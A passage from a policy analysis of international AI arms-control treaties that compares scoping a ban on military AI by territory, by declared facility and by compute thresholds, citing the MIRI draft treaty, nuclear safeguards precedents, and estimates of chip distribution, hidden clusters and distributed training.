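A zone has little effect if it leaves out the countries with most of the compute. According to Epoch AI's October 2026 count, 72% of the compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries.

Other estimates also show an American lead but differ on China's capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that China had 14% of the world's advanced AI clusters in 2025. Europe 2031 puts China's current share at about 11.5% measured by the electricity its chips draw, but only about 5% measured in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips perform less computation for the same power. Abecassis and colleagues report 231,000 H100-equivalents in China in October 2025, although Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggled chips alone is almost three times as high. The lower figure probably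 covers only known data centres. Governments would want better numbers before deciding how much they would lose from a zone.

Europe has about 5% of the total. The large AI data centres that companies have publicly reported there seem to have less computing power combined than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They found no large publicly known concentration of AI chips operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. China's sites are also much smaller than the biggest American ones. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

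Latin American governments had an easier decision in 1967, because joining their treaty meant promising not to acquire weapons they didn't have. Its preamble describes their territories as "wholly free from nuclear weapons". Nuclear-armed states stayed outside the zone and only had to respect it. An AI zone on the same plan might attract states with few chips, but it would therefore cover little compute. If it copied the treaty's exception for the continental United States, it would leave out most of the world's AI compute.

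The United States and China could instead create a zone that included themselves. That would cover most of the compute, but it would amount to a near-global ban on military AI, and the zone's borders would hardly limit its scope. Their armies would have to give up systems at home, where governments most want to keep them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a state without domestic compute risks losing access to foreign suppliers in a crisis, when its forces need it. The same fear would make each power reluctant to exclude its military from data centres on its own soil.

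Compute may spread out over time. Europe 2031 expects countries other than the United States, China and those in Europe to hold around 11% of it by the end of the decade, and the American share to be a little under 70% in 2031. Even on that forecast, a zone that excluded the United States and China would leave out most of the hardware.

### What a zone could still do

A small zone could keep military work out of a place that several countries share. Suppose a group of states built an international data centre for medical and climate research. They could agree to ban military use of the compute on its grounds and give every member the right to inspect. Members could still use military AI at home, so they would give up relatively little. The site's managers would decide who got an account, which is much easier than tracking every tenant in a country's commercial data centres.

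There are precedents for very small zones. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a nuclear-weapon-free zone can be a single country or even part of one. Mongolia declared itself free of nuclear weapons, and the treaty on German unification did the same for the territory of the former East Germany. Under Plan A, Mongolia would also host American data centres, in a location meant to expose the hardware to a rival's attack. A neutral host in a peaceful zone would instead be meant to give rivals less reason to attack.

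Host governments have a good reason to want a ban on military AI work in their territory. The preamble to the Treaty of Tlatelolco warns that nuclear weapons in any Latin American country would make it a target. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Iran's military has publicly threatened AI infrastructure in the Gulf, including OpenAI's planned Stargate site in the Emirates, and that one estimate put the price of $100 million of war insurance there at $5 million after the fighting began, a nineteen-fold rise. A ban might make a host safer, but only if potential attackers believed it was being followed. That would require inspectors from countries they trusted, who could see enough of the customers' work to confirm it was civilian.

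Outside powers could sign protocols like those for nuclear-weapon-free zones, promising not to run military work on compute in the host country. An AI treaty could also borrow the inspection rule in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, under which any party that suspects a violation can state its reasons and demand a special inspection, normally at its own expense. The AI version would need to protect medical records and trade secrets, since a rival might request inspections just to see them.

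Oceans and orbit may suit a territorial ban better than land does, because almost nobody has AI chips there yet. According to the Federation of American Scientists, President Nixon argued in 1969 that a seabed treaty would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start". Governments could agree now to keep large military data centres out of orbit and off the deep seabed. Nobody knows how valuable the option they would be giving up is, and agreement would be harder to reach once companies or armies had built facilities they wanted to protect.

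A shared project on land would probably face more resistance from its own members. Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized countries pool their compute to build advanced models, and want the partnership to minimise its use of chips that are in non-member states or belong to foreign companies. That would make a peaceful-use zone easier to run. But they also say the project is essential to members' national security, and warn against basing defence planning on models whose suppliers can withdraw permission to use them. Countries that joined for those reasons might refuse to bar their armies from using the shared compute.

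## Can the scope be drawn by facility?

A treaty that draws its scope by facility can list data centres by name ("No party may use a data centre listed in Annex A for military purposes") or describe them ("any site with more than 1,000 AI chips"). A list is easy to apply, but somebody has to decide what goes on it and keep it up to date. A description covers new sites as soon as they open, but it only helps if somebody finds them. The MIRI draft combines the two by describing the groups of chips it covers and requiring each government to bring those chips into sites that the government declares.

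### What makes a covered chip cluster

Scher and colleagues use the term "covered chip cluster" for a group of chips that the rules apply to. Chips would count as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same job. The group would be covered if its total computing capacity or total memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which is 15,824 trillion FLOP/s of computing capacity or 1,280 gigabytes of memory.

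The figure of 25 gigabits is a compromise. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), it is slower than the links between AI machines in a data centre but faster than almost any home or ordinary office connection, so people wouldn't exceed it by accident. The memory test was added later. An earlier version of the definition, in If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, counts only computing capacity.

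The two tests catch different hardware, as some examples show.

| Hardware in one building | H100-equivalents | Memory | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers with eight H100s each | 16 | 1,280 GB | No, because neither total exceeds the limit |
| Three servers with eight H100s each | 24 | 1,920 GB | Yes, on both tests |
| 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips | About 30 | 1,024 GB | Yes, on capacity |
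| Ten of NVIDIA's H200 chips | 10 | 1,410 GB | Yes, on memory |
| One GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips | About 180 | Over 13,000 GB | Yes, on both tests |

An army's clusters count in the same way as a university's. Smaller groups of chips can stay in offices, laboratories or barracks, as long as nobody pools them, moves them between sites to avoid monitoring or uses them for prohibited training.

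Sixteen H100s are very few for training a large model but plenty for running one. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a cluster of only a few, and puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. A model of that size would fit in the memory of the two eight-chip servers in the table. An army could therefore produce its daily target list on hardware that nobody has to declare. This is not a problem for the MIRI draft, which allows continued use of existing models, but it would be a serious gap in a treaty against military use. Closing it would mean registering single servers, including those of many universities and small firms.

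### Bringing the chips into declared sites

Each government would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find the covered clusters in its jurisdiction and bring them into declared facilities. It would also give the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would need approval, and the government would have to give 14 days' notice. Broken and surplus chips would stay on the register and count as working chips until the technical body certified their destruction.

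Most large sites would stay where they are. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could remain in private hands once its owner added the necessary security and monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move into a manageable number of secure sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could encourage this by buying chips or subsidising electricity. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within 12 hours, and the technical body could tell a government to use fewer sites.

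The deadline is ambitious. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large data centres in days or weeks, but accept that moving chips could take longer because the receiving sites may need more space. Building a large data centre takes about two years.

A staged version would start with the easiest sites. Governments would declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. This would give inspectors time to build up their capacity, but *If Anyone Builds It* warns that it would also give states more opportunity to set up secret sites.

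Earlier arms control agreements used similar registers. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty listed capital ships and their tonnage. States have declared 97 production sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic arms, barred both countries from keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites, where inspectors might have confused them with space-launch rockets. For the same reason, the MIRI draft asks governments to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers. The draft acknowledges that this may not be worth the trouble, since data centres commonly house both.

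Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the MIRI draft requires consolidating chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a global register of chips, customer checks by sellers, and limits on computation built into the hardware. Scher and colleagues think current chips are too insecure for remote monitoring, and cite an estimate that chips able to withstand tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they see destroying the chips as the only alternative to keeping them in known buildings.

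### The dispute over 16 chips

Readers of the draft objected to the limit of 16. One critic calculated that 16 H100s, running at half their top speed, would take nearly 2,000 years to match the largest known training runs, which used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Runs of that size hadn't caused a catastrophe, so the critic thought a looser limit would be safe. The critic assumed that better algorithms would cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The critic wanted a hidden cluster to need about 50 years to do that much work, which gave a limit of about 64 H100s.

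One of the drafters replied that the limit had to match the draft's own ban on training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is 1/500 of the critic's starting figure. The drafter also preferred to count calculations at 8-bit precision, which an H100 can do about twice as fast. On that basis, 64 chips would reach the training threshold in six months and 16 would take two years. The two sides disagreed about the number of chips mainly because they disagreed about how much training is dangerous.

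The critic's allowance for better algorithms is the weakest part of the calculation. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a tenfold improvement takes about two years, and in about 15 months 16 chips will be able to do what 64 do today. Threefold is at the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, which run up to sixtyfold. Both the critic's figure and the drafters' could therefore last for decades only if the draft's restrictions on research worked very well. The 2025 book on which the website is based treated an even lower number, eight chips, as clearly safe, and Scher and colleagues accept that the limit may have to fall to that level.

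Their draft would let the head of the technical body lower the limit at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, though. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

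A critic objected to the suggestion that an H100 is thousands of times more powerful than a consumer's computer, arguing that it should be compared with a gamer's graphics card. A drafter agreed that an H100 is probably less than ten times as powerful as the best consumer cards, and expected the treaty to control some desktop cards sold for AI work. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex. If the annex included graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory, 41 of them in one building would be a covered cluster. Few households would own that many, but a university laboratory or an animation studio might.

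### How nuclear safeguards separate civil and military sites

For decades, nuclear inspectors have dealt with several countries that have both power stations and bombs. Three arrangements are useful precedents for a list of data centres.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept safeguards, and other countries complained that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson therefore offered to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA except those "with direct national security significance". Under the agreement that followed, which took effect in 1980, the United States gives the agency a list of eligible facilities, and the agency chooses which to inspect. The list has contained more than 200 sites, but the agency has inspected only a few at a time because it has more reason to spend its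 budget in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

This arrangement addressed the complaint about fairness, but it was never meant to restrict the American weapons programme. The United States decides which sites are eligible and can take one off the list. If an AI treaty let each government write its own list, governments would leave out the data centres that mattered most to their armed forces. Inspectors could confirm that the listed sites were used for civilian work, which might reassure foreign customers, but they would learn nothing about how much military work the country was doing elsewhere.

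India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it exploded its first nuclear device in 1974. India's list came out of a bargain with the United States, which offered in 2005 to reopen civil nuclear trade if India separated its civil facilities from its military ones. In a separation plan published in March 2006, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 conventional power reactors, including some still under construction, under safeguards by 2014. Six of the 14 were already under safeguards or due to be, so the plan added eight. The remaining eight of the 22 stayed outside safeguards, along with the country's fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. India also kept the right to decide whether each future reactor would be civil or military.

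A country can therefore divide a mixed industry site by site if it gets enough in return. A comparable bargain for AI might offer advanced chips to a government that put most of its data centres under inspection. But critics of the Indian deal pointed out that imported uranium for the civil reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for its other reactors and for bombs. Compute is at least as easy to substitute. If a government moved its hospitals' and universities' computing into inspected data centres filled with imported chips, that would free capacity in the rest for its army.

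The Indian plan also kept a facility off the civil list if it was inside a larger complex of strategic importance, even if the facility itself normally did no strategic work. This avoids having foreign inspectors walk past secret buildings. On a cloud company's campus, the same rule could remove a dozen civilian data halls from inspection because the army rented one other hall.

The third arrangement covers submarine fuel. The IAEA's model agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use other than weapons. The state has to inform the agency, show that it hasn't promised to keep that material in peaceful use, and promise not to make explosives from it. The agency learns the amount and composition of the material outside safeguards, but it can't veto the military activity or demand classified information about it.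 Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. No country used the rule for decades, but Australia and Brazil, which both plan to have nuclear-powered submarines, have since opened talks with the agency about the first arrangements under it.

A similar rule could let a government take a stated number of chips out of inspection for permitted military work, such as planning supplies. The army could keep its work secret, while rivals would at least know how much compute it was using outside inspection. However, inspectors can measure whether any of a submarine's fuel is missing when it is returned, but they could not tell what a returned chip had been used for, because the work leaves the chip unchanged.

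The allowance would also have to be very small, since even 1,000 H100s could complete a prohibited training run within two weeks. For a treaty against military use, the number of chips would matter less than how the army used them, which inspectors could not see under this rule.

### One cloud, many customers

Reactors and submarines rarely switch between civil and military work, but a cloud company can reassign a server from one customer to another within minutes. AMC Insights (2026), published by Uppsala University's centre for nuclear disarmament, identifies this as a weakness in comparisons between AI and arms control treaties. A cluster of chips used for military work can also train medical models, whereas sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a joint cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and all four also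 rent computing to ordinary businesses.

A treaty that lists facilities would have to class the data centre shared by the hospitals and the army as either civilian or military. If it listed the building as civilian, the army would have to leave, but it could move its work to an unlisted site without breaking any rule. The hospitals might be safer without a military operation in the same building, but the army would strike the same targets. If the treaty classed the building as military because of the army's afternoon work, the hospitals' harmless rotas would count as activity at a military site.

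Drafters could reduce the problem by listing clusters rather than whole buildings. The MIRI draft's register would already record serial numbers and connections, so a government could assign particular racks to the army and put the rest under civilian rules. Cloud companies already keep separate facilities for some government customers. Separation would cost money because neither side could use the other's idle chips, and sharing spare capacity is a large part of why cloud computing is cheap. It would also need software controls to stop the army from sending work to civilian racks over the network.

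An occasional visit wouldn't reveal whether a company was respecting this separation. AMC Insights recommends continuous monitoring of compute as the main check, with on-site inspections as the fallback. That would help enforce a ban on large training runs, but monitors looking for military work would need to know a lot about each customer.

### Sites that nobody declares

A register includes only the sites that governments put on it, so its value depends partly on how well others can find the sites they leave off. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of that size. A site with 1,000 has coolers like those on a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits entirely in a 12-metre shipping container. In a test, one program that searches satellite images recognised every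 data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below.

The MIRI draft covers clusters a few hundred times smaller than the smallest ones satellites can reliably detect. To find clusters between those sizes, foreign governments would depend heavily on sales records, electricity data, informants and the honesty of local authorities. Scher and colleagues think these sources together could account for most chips, but acknowledge they may not be enough if a state deliberately undermines its own search.

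Koopmanschap and Barten also tried to estimate how much hardware could be hidden. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its data to particular owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. This gives a rough and very high upper limit on the size of the largest secret cluster. They conclude that outsiders can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site of the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

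Smuggling makes the records less reliable. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified three routes by which restricted NVIDIA chips probably reach users in China, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes. Barnett adds that governments expecting a treaty might stockpile chips.

The main reply is that the search gets easier once the treaty is in force. If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a declared site, they only have to find the chips that already existed when the treaty took effect, and those chips age. This is a good reason to begin tracking early. The argument is weaker for military inference, because an army would need only a few old servers to produce target lists in secret.

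### Work spread over many small sites

Developers can also divide a large training run among several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Krys, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two often-confused ways of doing this: distributed training, in which a developer links several clusters, and decentralised training, in which members of a community contribute their own computers. Both rely on newer algorithms that send less data between machines.

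*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the example of a training run that needs 100,000 H100s. A developer could put them in one conspicuous building or in 20 data centres with 5,000 each. A treaty that listed only giant sites would miss all 20. The MIRI draft would cover all of them, because 5,000 chips is over 300 times its limit. Only training spread over a much larger number of very small groups of chips could evade the draft.

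Training a model across distant sites is harder than training it at one, but this may change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents, and warns that large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade. It attributes the most sceptical view to Mueller, that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over all networked computers.

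Mueller makes a strong case that a list of buildings will not work indefinitely. The argument is less convincing for the near future, because 10 billion parameters is small by current standards and the largest models are still trained in enormous data centres.

MIRI's researchers responded to this problem by including a new memory limit in their definition. The draft already banned spreading a training run over small groups of unregistered chips, but proving that any one group was taking part would have been hard. MIRI estimates that the new limit would nearly double the cost of such an operation and require five times as many sites, bringing the total to tens of thousands, each with technicians who might report it. These figures are uncertain because they come from a simulation that extends published experiments to untested scales, but more sites do mean more chances of discovery. *Does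 Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* also recommends forensic accounting, because anyone hiding that much hardware has to pay for it.

If these measures aren't enough, Barnett suggests lowering the limit further, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or giving the task to intelligence agencies. Each option would make the treaty more intrusive but do little about military inference, which an army can divide into small jobs and run on machines that aren't linked.

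### Leaving out the army's own sites

Governments will probably want to keep military data centres off any list. Barnett expects that some may refuse to let others track the chips at these sites, and points out that even an honest state could not then prove it had nothing to hide. An exemption for military sites would weaken a limit on dangerous training and remove most of the point of a treaty against military use.

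The MIRI draft compromises by making inspections of such sites less intrusive. A treaty could also copy one feature of the submarine rule and require armies to report how many chips they hold, but not how they use them. Rivals could compare that number with sales records and electricity use. If the total were too small for a prohibited training run, they might accept not seeing inside the sites. With a limit as low as MIRI's, however, the army could hold very few chips.

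This compromise works only for limits on training. However few chips a facility has, an army could still be using them to choose targets with AI, so a facility clause meant to prevent that would have to let inspectors into the places where armies least want them.

### Would a list help an attacker?

A register that shows where a country keeps its AI chips would be useful to anyone planning to bomb or sabotage them. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem with their missiles, and under START I they exchanged coordinates and site diagrams in a classified agreement. An AI treaty could also keep its register confidential, which would protect sites from terrorists and countries outside the treaty, but not from the rivals who received it.

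The extra danger is limited for large data centres, because satellites can already see them and many companies announce them. It would be greater for smaller military sites. The MIRI draft makes the problem worse by design, since one reason it gives for gathering chips in known places is that other parties could disable them more easily if a government broke the agreement. An army that relied on those chips in wartime would therefore have a reason to keep some elsewhere.

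A list can also protect the sites on it. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. Governments could make the same promise about data centres that they declared civilian and opened to inspection. This would benefit hospital systems, as well as cloud companies whose customers worry about attacks. But the promise would last only as long as rivals believed that no army was using the buildings, and a government at war would be tempted to move its target lists there because the enemy had agreed not to bomb those sites.

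## Can the scope be drawn by an amount of compute?

A scope clause can set a numerical limit instead of naming a country or a building: "No party may train an AI model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP." The rule then applies everywhere, and an inspector doesn't need to know who is training the model or why. Scher and colleagues point out that international agreements often use numerical caps, which prevent arguments about what a word means. But the amount of compute is only a proxy, and a rather poor one for a treaty against military use.

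### What the drafts count

A limit on total training compute caps the number of calculations used to set a model's parameters. Drafters can set a separate, lower limit for post-training, because most of the computation is already done when a developer starts from a finished model. A limit on processing speed, in FLOP/s, restricts how large a connected group of chips can be or how fast a model can run.

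Koopmanschap and Barten found numerical compute limits in four of the eight proposals they compared. Two of the four set far higher limits than MIRI does. One is *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The other is *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's online essay *Keep the Future Human*. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Miotti wrote in 2023, sets a limit a thousand times lower than the one in *A Narrow Path*.

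| Proposal | Bans training above | Supervises training above | Post-training | Processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Banned above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Monitored above 16 H100-equivalents (1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s) |
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | No separate limit | No limit |
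| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Licence needed for changes that increase capability | Banned above 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, licensed above 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Keep the Future Human | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Added to the original model's total | Banned above 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, reported above 10<sup>18</sup> |

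Koopmanschap and Barten's table lists 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as a ban in its entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues. That entry is doubtful, because Al Ramiah and colleagues' discussion of thresholds mentions the figure only as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. But Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the table may reflect what the group intended.

The drafts also define an operation differently. Chips can calculate with numbers of different lengths, and shorter numbers are faster to process. The MIRI draft counts the operations a developer actually performs or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever total is higher. The compute-cap treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers now do most large training runs with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so on a literal reading that treaty would leave out most of the work it is meant to limit.

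### From chips to FLOP

The compute a cluster can supply is the number of chips multiplied by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice (the utilisation), and the number of seconds they run. The table below uses 990 trillion FLOP/s for an H100 and a utilisation of 40%, which is realistic for a large training run.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
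|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 292 days | 80 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 292 days |

Scher and colleagues get shorter times for 16 chips, about a week and two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which together make the chips 2.5 times as fast.

On either set of assumptions, a limit on total FLOP gives very little warning at a big site. A company with 100,000 H100s could start a run in the morning and break the MIRI draft's ban by late afternoon. Monthly inspections would find only the finished model. A cluster of 16 chips would need years to reach the limit, so the MIRI draft can exempt clusters of that size.

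A cap on computing speed helps by making a forbidden total of compute slow to reach. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a cap of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, and hardware running continuously at that speed would take 116 days to perform 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. *A Narrow Path* proposes a cap of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, which is about the combined full speed of 10,000 H100s. At that speed, the same total would take more than three years.

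But speed caps depend on deciding which chips belong together. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 2025 Google DeepMind research in which models trained across separate groups of chips needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth developers previously needed, with similar results. They also warn that a developer could split a large training run into pieces that each stay below a cap. A treaty's cap would have to apply to the pieces combined, and someone would have to notice that they belonged to the same model.

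### When a proxy stops tracking its target

In law, a proxy is something measurable that stands in for a rule's real purpose. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a proxy for safe driving. Some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50, but the limit is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to "drive safely".

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, examines what happens when a proxy fails. A rule is underinclusive if it misses conduct it was meant to stop, and overinclusive if it catches conduct nobody objected to. One of its examples is the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids states to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union soon developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a full circuit. The missile didn't break the rule, because an object isn't in orbit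 until it has gone round once. The two superpowers didn't agree on a ban covering such missiles until 1979.

With AI, the proxy is further from the purpose. *Keep the Future Human* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. There is good evidence that compute is connected to capability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that models have generally grown more powerful as developers trained them with more data, parameters and compute. The relationship is loose, however, because the FLOP total also depends on the model's architecture and training method, as Cravath's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) explains, and developers keep changing both.

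A treaty that used an amount of compute to limit military use would also need that amount to indicate the purpose, which it doesn't. A model's training total is the same whether the model is preparing a hospital rota or ranking military targets.

### Running a model trains nothing

Suppose an army has 16 H100-equivalents, the most the MIRI draft lets anyone keep outside monitored facilities, and runs a licensed language model on them. The model needs 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token, which is typical of a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each one. Chips are often idle during text generation while data loads from memory, so assume 20% utilisation.

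The chips then perform about 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and produce nearly 16,000 tokens a second, or 1.4 billion a day. At the 100,000 tokens per target assumed earlier, that is enough for more than 13,000 targets a day, compared with roughly 1,000 on the first day of the American campaign in Iran. In a year the chips would perform around 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The MIRI draft would require inspectors to approve a training run of that size in advance, but the army isn't training anything, so none of this compute counts toward any of the training limits.

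*Keep the Future Human* would cap the speed at which a model runs as well as its training compute, so its limits would at least apply to inference. But its speed cap of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s is over 6,000 times the top speed of these 16 chips. The cap is meant to stop a runaway superintelligence, and producing target lists takes far less computing power.

Lowering the speed cap wouldn't solve the problem. One H100 at full speed can work through 1,000 targets in under six hours, and a cap low enough to prevent that would also stop the hospital and most offices from using the model. No compute limit would block the target list but allow the rota, because the two jobs need similar amounts of computation.

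### How capability gets under a training limit

Inference matters less for a treaty that aims only to stop dangerous models. Such a treaty is weak for a different reason: developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of training compute.

Better algorithms are the steadiest of these. At the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. A result that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> in a year and about 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years. Sixteen chips can perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 18 days, which the MIRI draft would allow without permission. On the same trend, the compute needed to match Grok 4 would fall below 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under six years. If progress were sixtyfold a year, the highest estimate that Barnett cites, that fall would take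 about 18 months.

Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues report an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind most of today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress. They worry more about jumps than about the trend, because with a steady decline governments would have plenty of notice that their compute threshold was out of date.

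Post-training takes even less compute. *Beyond the Threshold*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a developer can fine-tune a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to show harmful abilities in a particular field, using a tiny fraction of the original compute. The army in the example could similarly post-train its model on a billion tokens of old intelligence reports. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, so this would need roughly 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or a little over a day on the 16 chips. That amount of compute is about 1/17 of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold and 1/170 of its threshold for banning post-training.

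MIRI's limit on post-training has the narrower purpose of preventing large modifications of old models. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for any modification that increased a model's capability, however little compute it took. This rule is closer to what matters, which is capability, but someone would have to decide what counts as an increase and test for it. Compute limits are attractive because they avoid that difficulty.

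Developers can also spend more computation when they run a model. A "reasoning" model writes out its working at length before it answers, which often improves its results on hard problems. Our army could use its 1.4 billion daily tokens to study about 140 targets in great detail instead of 13,000 briefly, without changing the model's training total. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of these models, beginning with OpenAI's o-series, may be an early sign that training compute is becoming less decisive. Their draft keeps a list of approved AI techniques, but the list covers only methods that change a model's parameters, not others such as better prompting.

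Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. The student can pick up much of the teacher's ability with far less training of its own. Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train and the student took 10<sup>23</sup>. If inspectors counted only the student's own training, it would fall well below the threshold for MIRI's ban.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* propose an accounting rule to close this gap. A model's total would include all the computation that could have affected it, such as preparing its data and training any model that taught it. The student's total would include the teacher's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Fine-tuning would also add to the original total, so splitting the work into stages wouldn't lower the count. The count would stop only where a person had significantly changed the input material.

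This rule is sensible for a cooperative company with good records, but it would be much harder to apply to an army that had bought a data set from a contractor who produced it with a foreign model over the internet. The records needed to trace that history would be in several countries, and some might belong to governments outside the treaty. Much ordinary text online now also comes from AI systems, so almost any new model could inherit a little computation from models its developer had never heard of.

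### Models too small to count

Many military systems don't need a large language model. A program that recognises vehicles in photographs, for example, might need 10 billion FLOP to process one picture. If its developers showed it 10 million pictures 30 times each during training, the total would be about 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, including the extra work that training involves. A single H100 could do this in a little over six hours. The total is less than a thousandth of MIRI's threshold for reporting and less than a hundredth of the compute-cap treaty's lower limit.

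A general limit would have to be below 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to cover this program. It would then also cover a vast number of student projects and medical imaging tools, far too many for inspectors to examine.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* argues more broadly that a small system in a sensitive setting can do more serious harm than a huge one that never leaves a research laboratory. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue that customers put the same general-purpose model to many uses, so rules about the model may miss where risk arises. They would use technical proxies sparingly and aim rules at uses and effects. This criticism is hard to answer for military AI, because the danger of the vehicle-recognition program comes from the weapon it is connected to.

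The objection that a compute limit misses small military programs is weaker against a treaty on superintelligence. Nobody expects a vehicle-recognition program to escape human control, so such a treaty doesn't need to cover it. A numerical limit is also useful in such a treaty because it leaves small users unrestricted. The compute-cap treaty and the MIRI draft both set limits of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which would still unintentionally cover some civilian work, such as a very large model for weather forecasting or drug discovery. Only the MIRI draft has a procedure for exempting such work.

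A treaty could set a lower compute limit for models trained on certain kinds of data. A 2023 American executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A treaty could set a very low limit for models trained on aerial photographs of military equipment. Inspectors would then have to examine the training data, and they would have trouble classifying a data set that was equally useful for a non-military task, such as counting lorries at a border crossing.

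### Changing the number

The usual reply to all this is that governments can revise the limit. Several drafts provide for it:

- Under the compute-cap treaty, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, which the text itself calls "imperfect proxies". A later international agency would take over the job of adjusting them.
- The MIRI draft gives the task to its technical body, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Staff would learn how fast algorithms were improving by monitoring training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.
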